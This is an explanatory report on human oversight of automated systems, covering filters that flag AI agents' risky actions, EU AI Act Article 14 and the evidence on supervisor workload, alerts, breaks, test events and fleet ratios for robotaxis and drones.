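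Suppose ten of 10,010 actions are harmful. A person asked to approve every action would see about one harmful request in 1,000. A filter with Anthropic's error rates would block about eight of the harmful actions and 40 of the harmless ones. If the person reviewed only those 48 actions instead of all 10,010, one in six would be harmful, so paying attention would be much more worthwhile. But the other two harmful actions would go ahead without review.

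In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which the testers mostly approved. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both checks would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did even worse on the commands the filter missed than on the rest, so a tired human reviewer may add little protection where the filter is weakest.

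A careful reviewer may still do better than the filter. Anthropic describes the filter as "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers used AI to prioritise changes for review, and 13% used it to prioritise whole pull requests. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed review to agents more extensively than any other part of supervision, though some kept a human check because "agents and humans catch different types of errors".

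How well AI reviewers catch bugs depends on the knowledge required. In small experiments with five faulty functions each, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that they caught from 0% to 100% of the planted bugs, depending on the subject and the model family. Some bugs broke a professional convention that the code did not reveal, such as how insurers divide an annual premium. If an agent makes such a mistake because it lacks knowledge of the convention, a reviewer running on the same model will probably miss the mistake.

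Two systems of similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own mistakes. When people review only the cases a filter selects, they don't see the mistakes it misses, so they may trust it too much.

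### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

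The duty depends on what the system is for. It would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that fixes invoices. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so an on-the-loop arrangement can comply. It also sets no maximum number of systems per person and no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act is unclear about how much a supervisor must understand.

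Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so companies need to check the current text for the date that applies.

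## Measures that change how many systems one person can oversee

One person can oversee more machines if the machines need help less often, each interaction takes less time, or the machines can safely wait longer for help. The company also has to make sure somebody catches the faults the machines do not report. Some measures improve one of these but worsen another.

### Alerts in place of continuous watching

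A supervisor who looks at one of 40 cars at a time will be looking at the right car for about one unreported mistake in 40. A separate program that checks every car and raises an alert could do much better, provided it does not share the driving software's blind spots. Its designers must decide how sensitive to make it. Suppose each of the 40 cars makes one unreported dangerous mistake per 1,000 hours. The table compares two invented settings over 1,000 hours:

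| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that trigger an alert | 36 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| False alarms | 4,000 | 200 |
| False alarms per real alert | 111 | 8 |

At 30 seconds each, 4,000 false alarms take up only 3% of the supervisor's time. The bigger problem is that the supervisor learns that alerts are nearly always wrong. If supervisors act on every real alert under the strict setting but on fewer than two-thirds of them under the sensitive one, the strict setting prevents more accidents. A company therefore needs to measure how people respond to alerts as well as how many faults the program detects.

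Missed alarms also do more harm than the table shows, because supervisors who rely on alerts have little reason to keep scanning and will probably miss the remaining 4 or 16 mistakes too.

### Assistants that rank risks

An automated assistant can also rank risks and prepare a response. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested one at NASA with ten certified drone pilots (*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*). Each pilot supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire, in two 15-minute trials with the assistant and two without. The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message when the score changed. Once the score reached 50, the assistant preselected a response, such as sending a drone back to base, and the pilot decided whether to use it.

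In one scenario, a drone's battery began to drain unusually fast. All ten pilots acted when they had the assistant, but only two did without it. The other eight failed to act mostly because they did not notice the problem. When poor visibility affected all four drones, five pilots acted without the assistant and all ten acted with it.

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in objective performance. However, eight pilots dealt with the battery fault when they had the assistant but not when they lacked it, and no pilot did the reverse. If the assistant had no effect, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

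A more serious weakness is that the researchers scripted the assistant's messages, so the assistant never missed a fault or raised a false alarm. Nine pilots followed its recommendation in both scenarios. Doing so worked well in this study but would be dangerous if the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

The pilots rated their own awareness about the same with the assistant as without it, averaging 27.3 and 27.4 out of 46, although most of them had missed the battery fault without it.

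### Touch cues and the Cranfield study

Supervisors mostly work by sight, so a cue they can feel might reach them while they are looking elsewhere. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested this at Cranfield University with 18 students and research staff. Participants monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone using video, a vibrating vest, or both, and completed three trials in each of the six conditions.

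The vehicle travelled by itself for about ten seconds. A beep then sounded, and up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Vibrations on the participant's back showed the direction of each approaching vehicle, and for drones, vibrations on the chest or abdomen showed whether it was above or below. Participants reported what they had perceived, then rated their awareness and workload. The table gives their mean ratings:

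| Vehicle and cues | Awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Car, video | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| Car, touch | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| Car, both | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Drone, video | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Drone, touch | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Drone, both | 21.5 | 5.8 |

Touch cues significantly raised self-rated awareness, with or without video, and did not significantly change workload. With only 18 participants, the study could have missed a small increase in workload. Participants had lower awareness and higher workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car. But the drone task also had more possible hazard positions (14 versus eight) and a more complicated vibration code, so the difference may not come from flight itself.

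Participants who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than those who had only video. The vest signalled exactly where the programmed hazards were, but it could not have signalled a hazard the system had failed to detect. Wang and colleagues also cite a comparison in which such ratings were more closely related to people's confidence than to their knowledge. The NASA pilots' nearly identical ratings point to the same weakness.

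The vest trials were short and involved one vehicle at a time, and a beep signalled every hazard, so they don't show whether a vest would help someone supervising 20 vehicles late in a shift. That person would also need to know which vehicle a vibration referred to. In pilot tests, sweeping vibrations confused people when several hazards appeared together, so the researchers switched to vibrations at single points.

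A better visual display can also help, up to a point. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots used a headset that showed a miniature 3D model of a building inspection with up to 15 drones. They remained aware of the situation with five to ten drones, but with more they began reacting to exceptions instead of following the fleet. An early version automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots complained that they lost track of the wider mission.

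### Sharing machines among a team

Pooling machines among several supervisors shortens queues, but adding a person may not get much more work done. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search a simulated area for mines, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. In the harder version, with 14 robots, people working alone found an average of 28 mines in 20 minutes, while each pair found an average of 30.5.

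Working in pairs mainly reduced the workload. Each member answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone did, and reported 27% less time pressure. Nine of the 16 pairs were married couples and the rest were friends, so they may have cooperated more easily than colleagues on a changing rota would. Sharing control also created a new risk that two people would send a robot opposing commands, in which case it carried out the latest one.

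Many pairs divided the work. On average, the member who found more mines found 26, and the other found 4. Pairs that divided the mine-clearing robots more sharply found more mines (correlation 0.89). But Whetten and colleagues measured this division as the difference in how many of these robots each member controlled, so a pair could also score higher on this measure just by using more of them.

Specialist roles can lengthen waits, because an idle specialist cannot take another specialist's requests, but even a small gain in speed can make up for this. Suppose ten assistants take 30 seconds per request and are busy 90% of the time. Splitting them into two groups of five, each with half the requests, would raise the mean wait from 20 seconds to 46. If specialising also cut the time per request by 10%, the mean wait would be 16 seconds.

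Whetten and colleagues also simulated how much spare time a supervisor should have. Robots performed best overall when the supervisor had only enough of them to fill half of the available time, and could use some of the rest to help robots before their performance dropped to the minimum. The 50% figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that performance rises steadily with attention and falls steadily without it. Giving supervisors spare time also means paying for more of them.

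### Assigning machines by measured workload

A company could estimate each supervisor's workload and send new requests to whoever has capacity, instead of giving everyone the same number of machines. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) describes an attempt to predict workload with wearable sensors. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft while tracking a target, monitoring systems, managing resources and answering radio calls.

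The researchers trained their prediction models to match workload values from IMPRINT Pro, the same program that predicted overload for Wing's delivery pilots, whose measured workload generally stayed normal. A model that matches those values perfectly could therefore still be wrong about a real supervisor.

Low workload also does not prove that a person can safely oversee more machines, since the Wing pilots' awareness fell when their estimated workload was lowest. Hunt and colleagues found that sudden large transfers can also cause errors.

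Wearable sensors can fail, and staff may object to constant monitoring of their bodies. A company could start with information it already has, such as how many requests each person has open and when they last had a break.

### Shift length, breaks and other tasks

Schedules affect how well people notice problems, and some of the best field evidence comes from airport security. European rules limit continuous inspection of X-ray images to 20 minutes, after which screeners take a ten-minute break or do another task. In a four-month study at an international airport, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual 20.

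The longer-session group's detection rate stayed stable when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, its screeners sped up and missed more as the session went on. An earlier airport study cited in the paper found a similar pattern. Among screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, the detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

Buser and colleagues suggest considering sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. But their screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and sessions in the longer group averaged only 35 minutes. The data from the later minutes therefore came disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue.

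In a 60-minute simulation described in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, ten-minute breaks reduced distress but did not affect detection. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* says the evidence on breaks appears contradictory, perhaps because jobs differ. It also describes a risk index that combines time since the last break, break length, shift type, shift length and the number of consecutive shifts.

The kind of task probably matters a lot. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that experts reading mammograms mostly got better as they went on. One likely reason is that the image stays on the screen for as long as the reader needs it. Answering help requests from stopped cars is similar work, while watching moving cars for brief hazards is more like what Mackworth's radar operators did.

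Breaks also require more staff. May Mobility's pattern of ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work takes about 13% more people to cover the same desks. Twenty minutes on and ten off takes 50% more, unless people do other useful work between sessions. Staff who answer requests from a shared queue are easy to rotate, but anyone taking over the continuous watch of particular machines has to get to know the whole fleet first.

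Secondary tasks can relieve boredom, but they can also draw attention away from the machines. Parasuraman and colleagues found automation-induced complacency only when people had other tasks. It may be safer to give the supervisor a task that requires looking at the fleet, such as confirming the status of a different vehicle every few minutes. At eight seconds per vehicle, one check every five minutes would take less than 3% of the supervisor's time.

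### Inserting artificial test events

A more direct way to reduce missed faults is to make faults seem more common. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts recorded images of guns, bombs and other prohibited items into X-rays of real baggage. The system records whether the screener finds the item and gives immediate feedback. It typically adds a fake threat to 1–4% of bags.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding test trials helps people find rare targets. Students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 people, adding test trials raised the detection rate on the real trials from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people looked earlier at items that resembled the usual test target, but did not search more items.

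The benefit did not extend to unfamiliar targets. In another experiment, people searched for both a T and an O. When every test used the same letter, people got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Similarly, tests that always show a car drifting out of its lane may not help a fleet supervisor spot a car that has misread a school bus.

More frequent events also reduced misses in simulated video surveillance. In Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, participants missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but 25% when there were 25. A real fleet would produce far fewer than 25 events in two hours, and even adding one test an hour would fall far short of that rate.

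Test results can also show how well staff perform. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million test events from 728 screeners in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data as a measure*. When the tests were hard enough, about 100 events per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is sufficient for a rough indication of performance. The scores also predicted which screeners would catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through.

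The recommended reliability is at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for individual staff. By the study's formula, reaching that takes about 170 events, or most of a year at one test per shift. A company could judge a whole team much sooner by combining its members' results.

Tests are less useful if people can recognise them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners judged 34% of the images to contain visible flaws or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% when the system had projected the threat item onto a bag and 65% when it had projected it onto loose items in a tray.

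Testing supervisors with fake emergencies is riskier than testing baggage screeners with fake guns, because a bag can wait during the test but real cars keep moving. If the supervisor orders a real car to brake for a hazard that does not exist, another vehicle could hit it. Showing the fake emergency on an extra, simulated car would prevent this, but it would still take the supervisor's attention off the real ones.

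### Limits on the fleet

A company can also reduce the number of machines each person supervises when conditions make the work harder. In the earlier calculations, one assistant could serve 84 cars at 70% utilisation if each car made one 30-second request an hour. If heavy rain doubled the number of requests and each took 40 seconds, the assistant could serve only 31 cars at the same utilisation. With all 84, requests would arrive almost twice as fast as one person could answer them.

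The company would lose income by withdrawing cars, perhaps just when more people want a ride. It could instead call in more staff if the forecast gives enough notice. A sudden surge gives no such notice, so the company also needs a rule for holding the fleet.

The rule has to take effect before the queue becomes too long, because cars already on the road will keep making requests after the company stops sending out more cars. In the earlier example of a surge, requests reach ten assistants at twice the rate they can handle, so the queue grows to 60 cars in three minutes, and a request made at that point waits another three. A rule triggered by the request rate would act earlier than one triggered by the length of the queue. Waymo's alert for sudden rises in requests, added after the blackout, could be used to trigger it.

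Where the machines stop also matters. Delivery drones can wait on the ground and cars can wait in legal parking spaces, but ordering them all to stop at once would recreate the blockage the company wants to prevent. Aircraft already in the air cannot stop, so a company that holds take-offs must keep enough supervisors for every flight that has yet to land.

Another option is to let each machine decide whether its problem justifies joining the queue for the operator. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, simulated five boats that monitored water quality and shared one operator. If every boat had always asked for help, the operator would have been busy about 93% of the time.

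The boats learned by trial and error when to ask for help, based on the type of problem, their remaining tasks and the length of the queue. This reduced their total idle time by up to 68% compared with always joining a first-come, first-served queue. Boats that did not ask failed with a probability between 20% and 90%, depending on the problem, but a failure only caused a delay. A robotaxi could use the same approach when a wrong guess would only cause a delay, but not when it could injure someone.

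### A worked procedure for justifying a ratio

Suppose a robotaxi company wants ten assistants to share 400 cars, a ratio of 1:40. The assistants answer requests but do not watch the cars continuously. The figures in this example are invented.

The robotaxi company starts by measuring how often cars request help and how long each request takes to handle. In an example from Raeissi and Farinelli, 20 requests arrive in an hour and each takes five minutes, so one operator can handle only 12 of them. The company should measure during its busiest hours and in the worst permitted weather, and should measure handling time with the full number of cars, because switching between more scenes takes longer. It finds that each car makes 1.5 requests an hour and that each request takes an average of 40 seconds, including the time to understand the scene.

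Next, it sets the longest wait it can tolerate. A car stopped in a live lane may block an ambulance, so the company decides that no more than 1% of requests may wait longer than a minute. Standard queueing theory, with requests arriving independently and handling times varying randomly, gives these results for ten assistants:

| Cars | Ratio | Assistants' utilisation | Requests that wait over a minute |
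|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1:40 | 67% | 0.1% |
| 450 | 1:45 | 75% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 1:50 | 83% | 4% |

On an ordinary day, a ratio of 1:40 meets the limit comfortably, 1:45 just meets it and 1:50 does not. The company then tests failures that are not independent. If a power cut makes 100 cars request help at once, ten assistants who each spend 40 seconds on a car need ten rounds to help them all. The last ten cars wait six minutes for their turn, even if no other requests arrive. To start helping all 100 within a minute, the company would need 50 assistants.

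Hiring 40 extra people for a rare event probably doesn't make sense. With ten assistants, only 20 cars can depend on immediate help at the same time, so the company has to make sure the other 80 can clear the lane by themselves. If it cannot show this in a test, it should run fewer cars in any area where one failure could stop them all.

The company also has to test what happens when a car loses its connection. It should cut the connection on a closed course or in simulation at awkward moments, such as during a turn across traffic or just after an assistant has sent advice. Every car must reach a safe position without help and must never treat the lack of a reply as approval. The company should then disconnect many cars at once and time how long its field staff take to reach the last one.

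The final test covers faults that the cars do not report. Over several weeks, the company inserts 60 unannounced faults on simulated cars during the last hour of assistants' shifts, and a similar number early in shifts so that it can measure any decline. Some of the faults should be of types that assistants have never practised, because Becker and colleagues found that familiar tests helped only with familiar targets. A fault counts as caught only if the assistant responds before the simulated harm occurs.

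Suppose the assistants catch 12 of the 60 late faults, or 20%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 12%. Such a result would not be surprising with one assistant for every 40 cars and nobody watching continuously, and raising the catch rate by hiring would take far more people. The company can still justify the ratio for answering requests, but it must show that the cars are safe enough even if assistants miss 88% of unreported faults. If it cannot, it needs better software, a separate program that detects these faults in time, or a person watching each car.
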